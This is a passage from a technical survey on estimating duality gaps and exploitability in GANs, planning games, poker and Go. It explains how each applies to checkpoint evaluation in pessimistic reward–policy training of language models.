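| Data | Training | Estimated gap | Clusters covered | Samples near a cluster, out of 2,400 |
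|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | Stable | 0.04 | 8 of 8 | 2,375 |
| Ring | Unstable | 13 | 2 of 8 | 152 |
| Spiral | Stable | 0.14 | 20 of 20 | 1,999 |
| Spiral | Unstable | 1.22 | 1 of 20 | 1,724 |
| Grid | Stable | 0.03 | 25 of 25 | 2,370 |
| Grid | Unstable | 12.09 | 3 of 25 | 37 |

The estimated duality gap separates good runs from failed ones every time, but its size is a poor guide to how much of the data a generator misses. The failed spiral generator covers one cluster and the failed grid generator covers three, yet the spiral generator's gap is a tenth as large.

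A gap of 13 must come mostly from the discriminator. The experiments appear to omit the two factors of one half from the payoff, which puts the equilibrium payoff at $-2\log 2 = -1.39$. The payoff is a sum of logarithms of probabilities, so it is never positive, and the generator's exploitability is at most 1.39. At least 11.6 of the 13 therefore comes from the frozen discriminator, which must assign some artificial samples a probability close to 1 of being real.

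On seven clusters embedded in three dimensions, the duality gap of an unregularised GAN stayed small and steady until about 40,000 steps, then rose as the generator collapsed. The gap of a regularised version stayed close to zero. The experiment nearest to language modelling used SeqGAN, a GAN that generates short sentences. There, the gap tracked two likelihood-based measures of text quality and could be used to identify the best stopping point.

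### How close the estimates came to the true gap

Longer searches raised the estimates for failed models. For a ring model that had collapsed to one cluster, the estimate was 10.02 after 500 search steps, 11.3 after 1,000, 12.23 after 1,500 and 12.3 after 2,000. Another collapsed model went from 10.84 to 13.7 and was still climbing. Shorter searches therefore underestimated the gap, but this hardly matters for recognising a failure. Among models that covered all eight clusters, one estimate rose from 0.014 to 0.06 with longer searches, and another fell from 0.008 to 0.001. A longer search should find a response at least as good as a shorter one, so the fall suggests noise in training or measurement. Differences of this size are weak evidence that one healthy model is better than another.

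Grnarova and colleagues could compute a nearly exact gap for one-dimensional data from a normal distribution by searching a fine grid of generators and training the discriminator until it converged. Over the course of training, the quick estimate had a correlation of 0.81 with this gap and 0.89 with a version that trained both auxiliary networks to convergence by gradient descent. These strong correlations show only that the estimates rise and fall together, since an estimate that was always half the true gap would have a correlation of 1.

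An auxiliary generator can itself collapse and produce samples from a single cluster, but this feared source of error turned out to be harmless. It happened in a GAN that had reached equilibrium, but the frozen discriminator still gave those samples a probability of 0.489 of being real, and the estimated gap was 0.002. The gap depends on the best response's payoff, which a generator can achieve without producing varied samples.

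Grnarova and colleagues also tried a variant with no additional training. They saved ten snapshots of both networks over two epochs (passes through the data) and, for each checkpoint, picked the most damaging opponent among them. Including snapshots from later in the run generally worked better than using only earlier ones. Sidheekh and colleagues (2020) object that training may never have produced an opponent close to the worst one. This is a fair criticism of using snapshots in place of a search, but adding them to a search as extra candidates can only improve the best response found.

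### Why the one-sided loss often tracked quality better

The minimax loss, which is the generator's payoff against the best discriminator found, is one of the two terms used to calculate the duality gap. It often tracked sample quality better than the gap itself. During stable training on the ring, spiral and grid data, its correlations with the number of clusters covered were −0.97, −0.93 and −0.95, compared with −0.63, −0.59 and −0.71 for the gap. For simulated maps of matter in the universe, it also agreed better than the gap with all three statistics that cosmologists use to judge such maps.

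The reason is that measures of sample quality depend only on the generator. If the generator can reproduce the data, the minimax loss is the game's value plus the generator's exploitability, while the gap also includes the discriminator's exploitability. Grnarova and colleagues compared four GANs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and their results let us separate these two parts. The last two columns below show the generator's part, which is the minimax loss minus the equilibrium value of −1.39, and the discriminator's part, which is the rest of the gap. FID is the image-quality score used earlier, and lower is better.

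| GAN | FID | Minimax loss | Gap | Generator's exploitability | Discriminator's excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | 22.25 | −1.31 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Spectral normalisation and gradient penalty | 23.46 | −1.30 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Unregularised | 28.65 | −1.07 | 2.36 | 0.32 | 2.04 |
| Wasserstein with gradient penalty | 72.23 | −0.20 | 4.53 | 1.19 | 3.34 |

All three measures give the same ranking, but in every row the discriminator accounts for more than half of the gap. Its share is largest in the unregularised GAN, where the gap and the minimax loss also differed most during training. The gap's correlation with FID there was 0.32, compared with 0.88 for the minimax loss. Grnarova and colleagues suspect that the generator was improving while the discriminator got worse. With spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can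 change, the gap correlated slightly better with FID than the minimax loss did (0.93 against 0.85).

Sidheekh and colleagues point out in their 2021 paper that the minimax loss cannot show whether the game has reached an equilibrium, and that its best possible value differs between types of GAN. Estimating it also depends on a search for a discriminator, which can fail. In one test, Grnarova and colleagues replaced a generator's output with real images from only 2, 4 or 6 classes, and reported minimax losses of −1.69, −2.53 and −3.14. A discriminator that always outputs ½ scores −1.39 on any data. If these figures use the same payoff, the search returned discriminators that did worse than this constant output, probably because they had overfitted the search data. The ranking still agreed with FID, so a correct ranking does not show that the loss values are possible.

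### Searches that never leave their starting point

*Mind the (optimality) Gap* (2023) studies the distance between the discriminator's current loss and its ideal value, a simpler measure that needs no search. Across 100 random training settings for each of three GAN types, this distance had a medium to strong rank correlation with FID. But it can be zero even when a GAN has learned nothing, as with a standard GAN whose weights are all zero.

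A warm-started search fails on the same untrained GAN, much as it did earlier on the reward network with two zero weights. If the GAN's hidden layers use ordinary rectified linear units, both players' gradients are exactly zero, so neither auxiliary network changes and the estimated gap is 0. The true gap is at least $\log 2$, because the generator always produces the same point and a discriminator could easily learn to recognise it.

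Sidheekh and colleagues objected in 2020 that ordinary training can end in such places. In their experiments, the warm-started estimate settled near zero both for GANs that had converged and for many that had collapsed or diverged.

The search does not stall in every failed run. Grnarova and colleagues used the same kind of search and got estimates above 10 for their collapsed ring models, perhaps because those runs failed differently. Sidheekh and colleagues produced several of their failures by updating one network 15 times as often as the other, which can leave both networks nearly stationary, whereas a run that keeps jumping between clusters still has large gradients. The search doesn't always stall in successful runs either. In Farnia and Ozdaglar's freezing test, it quickly found improvements for all six generators.

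In *Generative Minimization Networks* (2021), Grnarova, Kilcher and colleagues trained GANs to minimise the estimated gap directly. They also plotted the estimate for a small two-player game with one bad stationary point and found high values there, even with short searches. Sidheekh and colleagues studied what appears to be the same game and got an estimate of exactly 0 at that point. The two results are compatible if the plotted points lie near the stationary point but not on it, because a small displacement gives the search a gradient.

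### Adding noise before the search

Sidheekh and colleagues create this displacement deliberately by adding a random number between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$ to every weight of the auxiliary network before each search. They leave its frozen opponent unchanged. They rely on a 2017 result by Chi Jin and colleagues on saddle points, where the gradient is zero but some direction still leads to an improvement. Gradient descent gets stuck from only a small part of the region around a saddle, so a random start is unlikely to get stuck. A local equilibrium has no nearby improvement, so the search should return to roughly where it began.

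The experiments compared the ordinary and perturbed estimates on the ring, spiral and grid data, two sets of small greyscale images, CIFAR-10 and photographs of faces, using four types of GAN in all. For converged runs, both estimates were close to zero. For diverged runs on images, the ordinary estimate was also near zero, but the perturbed one was clearly positive. On the ring data, fewer than 200 search steps were enough. The perturbed gap was also used as a reward for training a controller that decides which network to update next. A controller trained on the ring data made GANs on the grid data and on handwritten digits converge faster than a fixed schedule did.

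Noise helps a search escape a saddle point, but it doesn't make the search global. The small game shows this well because its payoff has a formula,

$$f(x,y) = e^{-0.01(x^2+y^2)}\Big[(0.3x^2+y)^2 + (x+0.5y^2)^2\Big],$$

with one player choosing $x$ to maximise it and the other choosing $y$ to minimise it. At the bad stationary point, $x = y = 0$, the perturbed estimate is 49.2. From the formula, however, the first player could raise the payoff from 0 to about 515 by moving to $x = 14$, so the estimate is less than a tenth of the true gap. At a second point, which Sidheekh and colleagues treat as an equilibrium with a true gap of zero, the perturbed estimate is 0.002. But moving $x$ from −12.4 to about 2 would raise the payoff from 207 to 758. The point is at best a local equilibrium, and a search that begins nearby cannot tell the difference.

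The radius $\sigma$ also affects the estimate. On the ring data, the estimate for a converged GAN rose steadily with $\sigma$ and varied more between trials, because larger noise sometimes pushed the auxiliary network too far to return. For collapsed and diverged GANs, the estimate rose steeply at small radii and then levelled off. Sidheekh and colleagues recommend a radius close to the standard deviation of the network's weights, which separated the three outcomes on this data.

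Their image experiments are less conclusive because they used larger noise radii for the diverged runs, 2.5 to 10 times as large on the greyscale images and 50 times as large on CIFAR-10 and the face photographs. Since more noise raises the estimate even for a converged GAN, some of the reported difference may come from the radius. A comparison between checkpoints should use the same rule for setting the noise and report the estimate at several radii.

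A positive perturbed estimate does not necessarily mean that training failed. Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, measured the curvature of each player's loss in GANs that produced good samples. The generator ended at a saddle point of its own loss, never at a minimum, so it could still improve if the discriminator stayed frozen. In real training the discriminator responds, and a step that would have improved the generator can then make it worse. Sidheekh and colleagues later found the same pattern in one of their own GANs, which led them to the proximal gap. A different test also suggests that GANs rarely reach equilibrium. Near equilibrium, the discriminator of a GAN that generates images by class should be able to classify images, but *UCD* (2025) found that a leading GAN's discriminator put the right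 class among its top ten only about 20% of the time.

### Negative estimates

The two groups disagree about whether an estimated gap can be negative. Grnarova and colleagues argue that a warm start prevents this if the optimiser works properly, because both searches start at the frozen pair's payoff and each changes it only in its own player's favour. Sidheekh and colleagues observed slightly negative estimates in converged runs and attributed them to the approximation.

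Neither explanation accounts for the held-out data. A search improves the payoff on the samples it trains on, but the improvement can disappear or reverse on new samples, so a warm start alone guarantees nothing about the measured gap. Noise is another cause because it can move the auxiliary network to a worse starting point, from which a short search does not recover.

### What carries over to reward–policy games

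The searches for a worst-case reward and a worst-case discriminator both train a neural network by gradient descent against a frozen opponent, usually from a warm start, and both can stall. But random noise in the weights is harder to use in the reward search, because a reward model must stay within the confidence set, while a discriminator may have any weights. The noise will usually push the reward model's data loss over the limit, and the search then has to bring the loss back down before the result counts.

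The policy side differs more. A GAN's generator has no KL penalty, and developers usually cannot compute the probability of its samples, so there is no practical formula for its best response. A language model has a KL penalty, and developers can compute the probability of its samples, so they can use the adjusted scores described earlier to detect, without gradients, that a search has stalled. Restarting a search by adding noise to the language model's weights can damage the text and increase the KL penalty. Starting from the reference policy avoids both problems.

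The KL penalty also provides a counterpart to the Jensen–Shannon theorem. *On the Convergence of Min-Max Langevin Dynamics and Algorithm* (2024) studies games in which both players have an entropy term with weight $\tau$, and proves that the gap is at least $\tau$ times the sum of the two players' KL divergences from equilibrium. A similar argument works with a penalty on the policy alone. Suppose the pessimistic policy $\pi^*$ and some reward $r^*$ in the confidence set form a saddle point. By the KL identity, $J(\hat\pi, r^*) = V^* - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)]$, and $J(\pi^*, \hat r)$ is at least $V^*$, so

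$$\mathrm{Gap}(\hat\pi, \hat r) \;\ge\; J(\pi^*, \hat r) - J(\hat\pi, r^*) \;\ge\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)\big].$$

With $\beta = 0.05$, a true gap of 0.01 means the policy's average divergence from the pessimistic policy is at most 0.2. In the GAN theorem, the distance is from the real data, so a small gap implies realistic samples. In reward–policy training, the distance is from the pessimistic policy, so the GAN correlations with image quality are not evidence that a smaller gap means better answers.

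The GAN results support ranking checkpoints by their worst-case payoff and reporting the two sides of the gap separately. Reporting both sides also lets readers bound the game's value, $V^*$. *Beyond Gaussian Assumptions* (2026), which proposes the same two-sided gap as a training diagnostic, proves that the frozen pair's payoff differs from $V^*$ by no more than the larger side. In the two-response game, the sides of 0.011 and 0.160 around a payoff of 0.499 place $V^*$, which is 0.5, between 0.339 and 0.510. The interval requires the true sides, and weak searches make it too narrow because they underestimate them.

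Snapshots are more attractive for language models than they were for GANs, because training a best-response policy requires a full reinforcement-learning run, while an auxiliary GAN can take seconds to train. Saved policies and reward models only need to be scored, and a saved reward model that passes the loss check is a valid candidate for the worst case. Snapshots are most useful when training has cycled, because an earlier adversary may exploit a weakness that the final one no longer does.

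## How game solvers measure exploitability, exactly and approximately

GAN researchers could check their estimates against a nearly exact duality gap only on one-dimensional data. In many planning problems and card games, researchers can compute the best responses exactly and measure how far a search that uses less compute falls short of them.

### The double oracle algorithm

*Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) studies a robot that has to cross a building while an adversary tries to watch it with hidden sensors. The robot chooses a route and the adversary places the sensors, and neither sees the other's choice. A predictable route would be easy to watch, so the robot generally has to randomise, and so does the adversary.

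A linear program can find the best randomized strategies, but it must include every possible sensor placement. The double oracle algorithm usually needs only a few of them. In each round, it solves a small game containing only the strategies found so far. Two procedures, called oracles, then compute each player's best response in the full game to the other player's strategy from that solution. The algorithm adds these responses to the small game.

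Suppose there are four routes and three possible camera positions, and the robot wants to minimise the number of seconds it spends in view.

| Route | Camera 1 | Camera 2 | Camera 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Starting with route A and camera 1, the run takes four rounds.

| Round | Robot's strategy | Adversary's strategy | Best route (lower bound) | Best camera (upper bound) |
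|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Camera 1 | B (2) | 1 (8) |
| 2 | B | Camera 1 | B (2) | 2 (6) |
| 3 | A ⅓, B ⅔ | Camera 1 ½, camera 2 ½ | C (3) | 1 or 2 (4) |
| 4 | B ⅓, C ⅔ | Camera 1 ⅔, camera 2 ⅓ | B or C (3.33) | 1 or 2 (3.33) |

In round 3, no route spends less than 3 seconds in view of the adversary's random camera, so the value of the game is at least 3. No camera sees the robot's random route for more than 4 seconds, so the value is at most 4. The difference between these bounds is the duality gap of that round's strategies. The gap falls from 6 to 4, then 1, then 0 over successive rounds. At zero, each strategy is a best response to the other in the full game, even though route D and camera 3 were never added to the smaller game. In pessimistic RLHF the policy maximises instead, so the best-response policy gives the upper bound on $V^*$ and the worst-case reward gives the lower bound.

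The proof that the bounds meet at the solution needs exact oracles. If the route search in round 3 had missed C and returned B, with a value of 4, both computed bounds would have been 4. Neither oracle would have had anything new to add, so the algorithm would have stopped with an apparent gap of zero. The robot's strategy would then have had a worst case of 4 seconds, when 3.33 is achievable.

An exact oracle for the robot takes little compute, because Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest path on a grid. With 92 sensor placements on a grid of 135 by 113 cells, McMahan and colleagues solved the game in 18 seconds and 30 rounds. Solving the full linear program took 8,713 seconds, partly because it ran low on memory. On a smaller grid with 32 placements, their method took 1.9 seconds and the full linear program took 56.8 seconds.

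They also describe a version of the problem that closely resembles pessimistic training with an ensemble. Three judges score a welding robot, each on one of speed, power consumption and precision, and any of them can eliminate it. The algorithm finds the policy that maximizes the lowest of the three scores. A developer could run the same loop with reward models as judges, but each call to the policy oracle would be a full reinforcement-learning run with no guarantee of finding the best response.

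### Planning with an unknown reward

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, include the effect of such imperfect oracles in their guarantee. An apprentice watches an expert without knowing the reward. The reward is a weighted sum of $k$ known features, and the adversary chooses the weights, which are non-negative and add up to one. If $\mu(\psi)$ lists the expected totals of the features under the policy $\psi$, and $\mu_E$ the expert's totals, the value of the game is

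$$v^* = \max_\psi \min_w\; w\cdot\big[\mu(\psi) - \mu_E\big].$$

Subtracting the expert's totals serves the same purpose as the baseline in the pessimistic payoff. The value is never negative because, for any fixed weights, the best policy does at least as well as the expert.

Their algorithm uses a best response on one side only. In each round, the planner computes a near-optimal policy for the current weights. The adversary then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy compares worst with the expert. After $T$ rounds the algorithm returns a random choice among the $T$ policies. With enough expert data, this mixture probably comes within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's value plus $v^*$ if

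$$T \ge \frac{9\ln k}{2\,(\varepsilon'(1-\gamma))^2}, \qquad \varepsilon' = \frac{1}{3}\left[\varepsilon - \Big(\varepsilon_P + 2\varepsilon_F + 2\varepsilon_H + \frac{2\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma}\Big)\right].$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor for future rewards and $\varepsilon_P$ is the planner's shortfall from the best response. The other errors come from estimating the policy's feature totals ($\varepsilon_F$), cutting the expert's recordings short ($\varepsilon_H$) and assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of the features ($\varepsilon_R$). If the error terms in the round brackets add up to half of $\varepsilon$, the algorithm needs four times as many rounds as it would without errors. If they add up to $\varepsilon$ or more, the theorem gives no guarantee for any number of rounds, so longer training cannot make up for a poor approximation to the best response.

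The mixture's value is the average of its policies' values, so at least one policy must do as well as the mixture under the true reward. This is of limited use for choosing a single checkpoint, because the developer doesn't know the true reward and so can't tell which policy that is.

### Regret over a set of rewards

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, give the adversary a different objective. For each possible reward, they compare the policy's value with that of the best policy for that reward. The largest difference is the policy's maximum regret, and they look for the policy that minimises it.

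Maximum regret is the largest policy-side gap that any reward in $C$ could produce. It is at least as large as exploitability, because the best-response value of every reward in $C$ is at least $V^*$. In the earlier two-response game, the policy $p = 0.7$ has a maximum regret of 0.246 and an exploitability of 0.161. The pessimistic policy has a maximum regret of 0.085 and an exploitability of 0, so a policy can have positive maximum regret even when no other policy has a better worst case.

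Their algorithm again produces two bounds. One step finds the policy with the least maximum regret over a short list of rewards, which gives a lower bound on the smallest achievable maximum regret. The next step searches the whole set for the reward under which this policy has the most regret, which gives an upper bound, and adds that reward to the list. The second step is slow, so they also tried a faster approximation that may pick a reward with less than the maximum regret. The error in minimax regret was well under 10% on average in small random problems. But the approximation gives only a lower bound on the policy's maximum regret, so the algorithm no longer has an upper bound or a guarantee of convergence.

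The regret calculation can also help choose which rewards to ask about. In problems with 50 unknown rewards, fewer than 100 yes-or-no questions, on average, reduced maximum regret to zero. At that point, the total width of the intervals of possible rewards was still 68% of its starting value. The questions concentrated on the few rewards that could change the choice of policy, which suggests that a developer could use the worst-case reward to decide which comparisons to collect next.

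A library of precomputed policies can replace repeated searches. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, build one from policies that are each optimal for some possible reward. They prove that if, for every reward in the set, the library's best policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the true best response, then the computed minimax regret is at most $\varepsilon$ too low and the chosen policy's maximum regret is at most $2\varepsilon$ above the minimum. The condition must hold for every reward, which limits how much the search error can vary between targets.

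The required library size depends mostly on the reward class. With two reward parameters, a complete library averaged 3 policies for 4 states and 11 for 64 states. At 64 states, it grew from about 10 policies with four parameters to 760 with six and 6,116 with eight. A partial library of 500 policies was still enough to bring the relative error in minimax regret below 2% with six parameters and 256 states. A neural reward model has far more than eight parameters, so a collection of saved language models is unlikely to give a useful $\varepsilon$.

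### Exact best responses in limit poker

Two-player limit Texas hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed, has about $9\times10^{17}$ game states. Visiting each state once at three billion per second would take ten years. In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) computed an exact best response in about a day on 72 processors.

A poker program cannot see its opponent's cards, so the probability that it bets with a given hand is the same whatever the opponent holds. Their largest speedup, which they estimate at about 110 times, comes from calculating this probability once for all of the opponent's possible hands. Sorting hands by strength made it quicker to work out who wins, and treating equivalent suits as one made the game tree 21.5 times smaller. The remaining work splits into 24,570 independent parts.

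This made it possible to compare match results with exact exploitability for programs from a 2010 competition. The figures are in thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per game. The middle column gives each program's average result against Rockhopper, the competition's top-ranked program.

| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 | 135 |
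| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | – | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

Match results against good opponents are a poor guide to worst-case performance. Hyperborean.IRO and PULPO did almost equally well against Rockhopper, but PULPO is three times as exploitable as Hyperborean.IRO. Rockhopper is more than twice as exploitable as either Hyperborean program. For comparison, a program that folds every hand loses 750, and a strong professional aims to win at least 50.

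The exact calculation also revealed a problem with measuring exploitability in a simplified game. Most of these programs group similar hands together, solve the smaller game, and use the solution in real poker. As the solver ran longer, exploitability kept falling in the smaller game, but in the full game it fell quickly and then slowly rose. Johanson and colleagues describe this as a form of overfitting. An adversary that can change only the last layer of a reward model, or choose only among a few ensemble members, also defines a simplified game, so the gap may shrink there while growing in the game the developer cares about.

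### Local best response

No-limit hold'em, in which players can bet any amount up to all their chips, has over $10^{160}$ decision points, far too many for the exact method. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, instead use a local search that plays against a poker program and looks one action ahead. The search has access to the program's strategy, so after every action it can use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each of the 1,326 hands that the program might hold. For each possible bet, it calculates how often the program would fold and how often the search's own hand would win if it doesn't, assuming no further bets. It then takes the most profitable action.

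Suppose the pot holds 10 chips and there is no bet to match. If the search's hand wins 55% of the time, checking is worth 5.5 chips. A bet of 10 makes the program fold 40% of the time. When it doesn't fold its hand is stronger, and the search wins only 45% of the time. The bet is worth

$$0.4\times10 + 0.6\,\big(0.45\times20 - 0.55\times10\big) = 6.1,$$

so the search bets. Whatever the quality of these decisions, they are legal poker, so the search's average winnings cannot exceed those of the true best response. They are a lower bound on exploitability.

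The bound can be loose even against a trivial opponent. With the competition's stack sizes, a program that always calls is exploitable for about 50 big blinds per hand. The best response waits until all the cards are dealt, then bets everything if it is more likely than not to win. The local search won 34 big blinds per hand because it bet everything as soon as its hand became the favourite. It won 49 when it was forced to wait until the last two betting rounds to bet, and nothing when it could only fold or call.

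The next table gives the estimates for four competition programs, in thousandths of a big blind per hand, under four versions of the search.

| Bets the search may use | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only fold or call | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 |
| Pot-sized or all-in, last two rounds | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 |
| 56 sizes, all rounds | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 |
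| 56 sizes, last two rounds | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |

Act1 appears to be the least exploitable program in three of the rows and by far the most exploitable in the other. Slumbot looks worse than Hyperborean 2014 in the second row and better in the last. Giving the search more options does not always raise the estimate. Slumbot's fell when the search could choose from 56 bet sizes instead of two. Because every entry is a valid lower bound, apart from sampling error, it makes sense to take the highest for each program. The resulting ranking is more credible than that of any single row, but it may still differ from the ranking by true exploitability because it compares only lower bounds.

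All four programs lose at least four times as much to a worst-case opponent as they would by folding every hand, yet less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand separated the top three in the 2016 competition. This main finding does not depend on the ranking.

Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that distinguishes every hand but considers only a few bet sizes. When the search used those bet sizes, it lost 536 per hand, although an exact calculation showed that a best response limited to those sizes would have won 90. With 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, the search won 2,403, so the program had a very large weakness despite the earlier negative estimate.

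### Learned best responses

Once the program under evaluation is frozen, finding a best response is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. Timbers and colleagues solve it with a tree search that samples the opponent's hidden cards from their exact probabilities, queries the frozen program for the opponent's moves, and uses a neural network to evaluate positions. They train the network on the search results. Its learned values replace the poker-specific assumption about future betting, but each experiment used about 128 specialised processors to generate games.

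In limit hold'em, the true values are available for comparison. The figures here are NashConv values from the version of the paper published in 2022. NashConv is twice the exploitability that Johanson and colleagues report.

| Frozen policy | True NashConv | Learned response | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1,500 | 1,500 (100%) | 1,500 (100%) |
| Always calls | 2,330 | 2,270 (97%) | 2,310 (99%) |
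| Acts at random | 8,800 | 7,960 (90%) | 5,690 (65%) |

The local search does well against the policy that always calls because its assumption about the rest of the hand is exactly right for that opponent. Against random play, the assumption is wrong and the search misses more than a third of the value.

The learned response also falls short by different amounts for different opponents and games. Against random play, it recovers 98% of the value in Leduc poker, which uses only a few cards, and 90% in limit hold'em. In no-limit hold'em, against a policy that calls half the time and raises otherwise, it won 47.9 big blinds per hand, while the best local search won 24.4.

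A search whose accuracy varies as much as the local search's can reverse a ranking of policies. If policy A is 40% more exploitable than policy B, and the search recovers 65% of the true value for A and 99% for B, the estimate for A will be 8% lower than the estimate for B. A developer comparing two language models would need evidence that the search recovers about the same fraction for both, or a gap between the estimates too large for uneven search quality to explain.

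A solver can train the best responses alongside the strategies instead of starting a new search each time. Martin and Sandholm (2023) propose two ways to do this in *ApproxED*. One trains a network that takes the current strategies as input and outputs a response to them. The other keeps several candidate responses for each player and uses whichever currently does best. It updates all the candidates, with larger updates for the better ones, because the others might never improve if only the best were trained.

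Both methods train the strategies to lower the estimated exploitability. Because the estimate is a lower bound, a strategy can lower it by becoming harder for the particular responses used in the estimate to exploit, without improving its worst case. The final measurement should therefore use a new search for responses that had no part in training.

### Go programs and their trained adversaries

KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, had a weakness that ordinary opponents had not exposed. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues froze KataGo and trained an adversary against it. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the players take each colour equally often, the value of the game is 0 and exploitability is at most 1. The adversary's win rate therefore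 implies that KataGo's exploitability was at least 0.94.

The adversary is a weak Go player that human amateurs can beat. Its best-known attack leads KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo rates as safe until it is too late to save. Human experts learned to carry out the attack without a computer. KataGo trained by playing against itself, and strong opponents rarely create such positions, so ordinary matches were unlikely to reveal the problem, no matter how many were played.

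Training against known attacks did not remove the weakness. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-built positions, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different network architecture. Some of the defended programs resisted the old attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all of them, mostly with variations on the same idea. Reusing the old adversaries for evaluation would have sharply lowered the estimated exploitability while a large weakness remained. For pessimistic RLHF, this is a strong reason to train new reward adversaries against the final policy as well as scoring it with saved ones.

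Exact calculations also help researchers compare training methods. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) provides exact exploitability for several games that are large for such calculations, including versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. Across thousands of training runs, specialised methods, including some based on the double oracle algorithm, did not outperform general policy-gradient methods such as PPO. Many researchers had expected the opposite, because plain self-play can cycle. The result is encouraging for RLHF, which already uses these general methods, but the games are small enough for a computer to check every line of play.

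## What a small gap says about the trained policy

The duality gap compares payoffs under the rewards in the confidence set, but a developer cares about the true reward $r^*$ behind the annotators' choices. If $r^*$ belongs to the set, the gap bounds how much true payoff the trained policy can lose.

### From the gap to the true reward

Compare the trained policy $\hat\pi$ with any other policy $\pi$, the comparator. Adding and subtracting payoffs under the frozen reward splits the loss into three parts:

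$$J(\pi,r^*) - J(\hat\pi,r^*) = \big[J(\pi,r^*) - J(\pi,\hat r)\big] + \underbrace{\big[J(\pi,\hat r) - J(\hat\pi,\hat r)\big]}_{\le\ \text{policy-side gap}} + \underbrace{\big[J(\hat\pi,\hat r) - J(\hat\pi,r^*)\big]}_{\le\ \text{reward-side gap}}.$$

The middle part is at most the policy-side gap because no policy earns more against $\hat r$ than the best response. The last part is at most the reward-side gap because $r^*$ is one of the rewards the adversary could have chosen. If $\hat r$ is in $C$ too, the remaining part is at most the comparator's own uncertainty, which is its true payoff minus its worst-case payoff. Hence

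$$J(\pi,r^*) - J(\hat\pi,r^*) \;\le\; \underbrace{J(\pi,r^*) - \min_{r\in C}J(\pi,r)}_{\text{comparator's uncertainty}} + \mathrm{Gap}(\hat\pi,\hat r).$$

This bound applies to payoffs, which include the KL penalty. The bound on expected reward alone adds $\beta$ times the comparator's divergence from the reference policy and subtracts $\beta$ times that of $\hat\pi$.

Published guarantees often leave out the gap because they assume perfect optimisation. Xu and colleagues start from the same three parts, drop the middle one because their policy is an exact best response, and bound the last one using the exact optimality of the reward. Liu and colleagues assume that the policy exactly maximises the worst case of the penalised objective $\eta J + L_D$. If it falls short by $\varepsilon$, their bound loosens by $\varepsilon/\eta$. With $\eta = 0.005$, the value in their experiments, a shortfall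 of 0.001 could reduce the reward by 0.2.

Ji and colleagues' bound accounts for unfinished training with a term proportional to $R\sqrt{c/T}$, where rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, $c$ is the optimal policy's divergence from the initial one, and $T$ is the number of rounds. They trained for three rounds. If $c = 3$, then $R\sqrt{c/T}$ would equal $R$, half the range of possible rewards, before multiplying by the bound's constant. The theorem also applies to a random mixture of the policies from all rounds, whereas they report benchmark scores for each round's policy separately.

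When payoffs are measured relative to the reference policy, its own payoff is 0 under every reward, so the gap alone bounds how far the trained policy can fall below the model that training started from. In the two-response game, the pair $p = 0.7$, $\hat\theta = 0.6$ has a gap of 0.171. If the true reward is $\theta = 0.2$, then before the baseline is subtracted, the trained policy earns 0.339 and the reference policy earns 0.500. The trained policy is therefore worse by 0.161, which is just within the bound.

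That bound requires the true gap. The weak searches described earlier estimated the gap of this pair at 0.080, half the actual loss. A developer who relied on that estimate would have set the bound on the loss too low, even with the true reward inside the set.

### When the set excludes the true reward

A gap of zero guarantees nothing if the true reward is outside $C$. In the earlier variant of the game, the data narrow $\theta$ to between 0.6 and 0.8, and the pessimistic policy, $p = 0.599$, has a gap of exactly zero when paired with $\hat\theta = 0.6$. If the annotators made systematic mistakes and the true value is $\theta = 0.2$, this policy earns 0.431, while the best policy would have earned 0.585. The reference policy would have earned 0.500, so training would have made the policy worse even though every calculation inside the set was correct.

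Label errors can push the true reward out of the confidence set, and collecting more data does not help. In their synthetic experiments, Zhang and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 30% of the comparisons. With a true reward difference of 3, the better response should win 95% of the time, but with these errors it wins only 68% of the time, which implies a difference of 0.76. A true difference of 1 shrinks to 0.37. As the dataset grows, the confidence set shrinks around these compressed rewards until it no longer contains the true one. The compressed rewards still rank any two responses correctly, but they change the trade-offs between prompts. An improvement of 3 on one prompt should count for 50% more than improvements of 1 on two others, but the compressed rewards make them almost equal.

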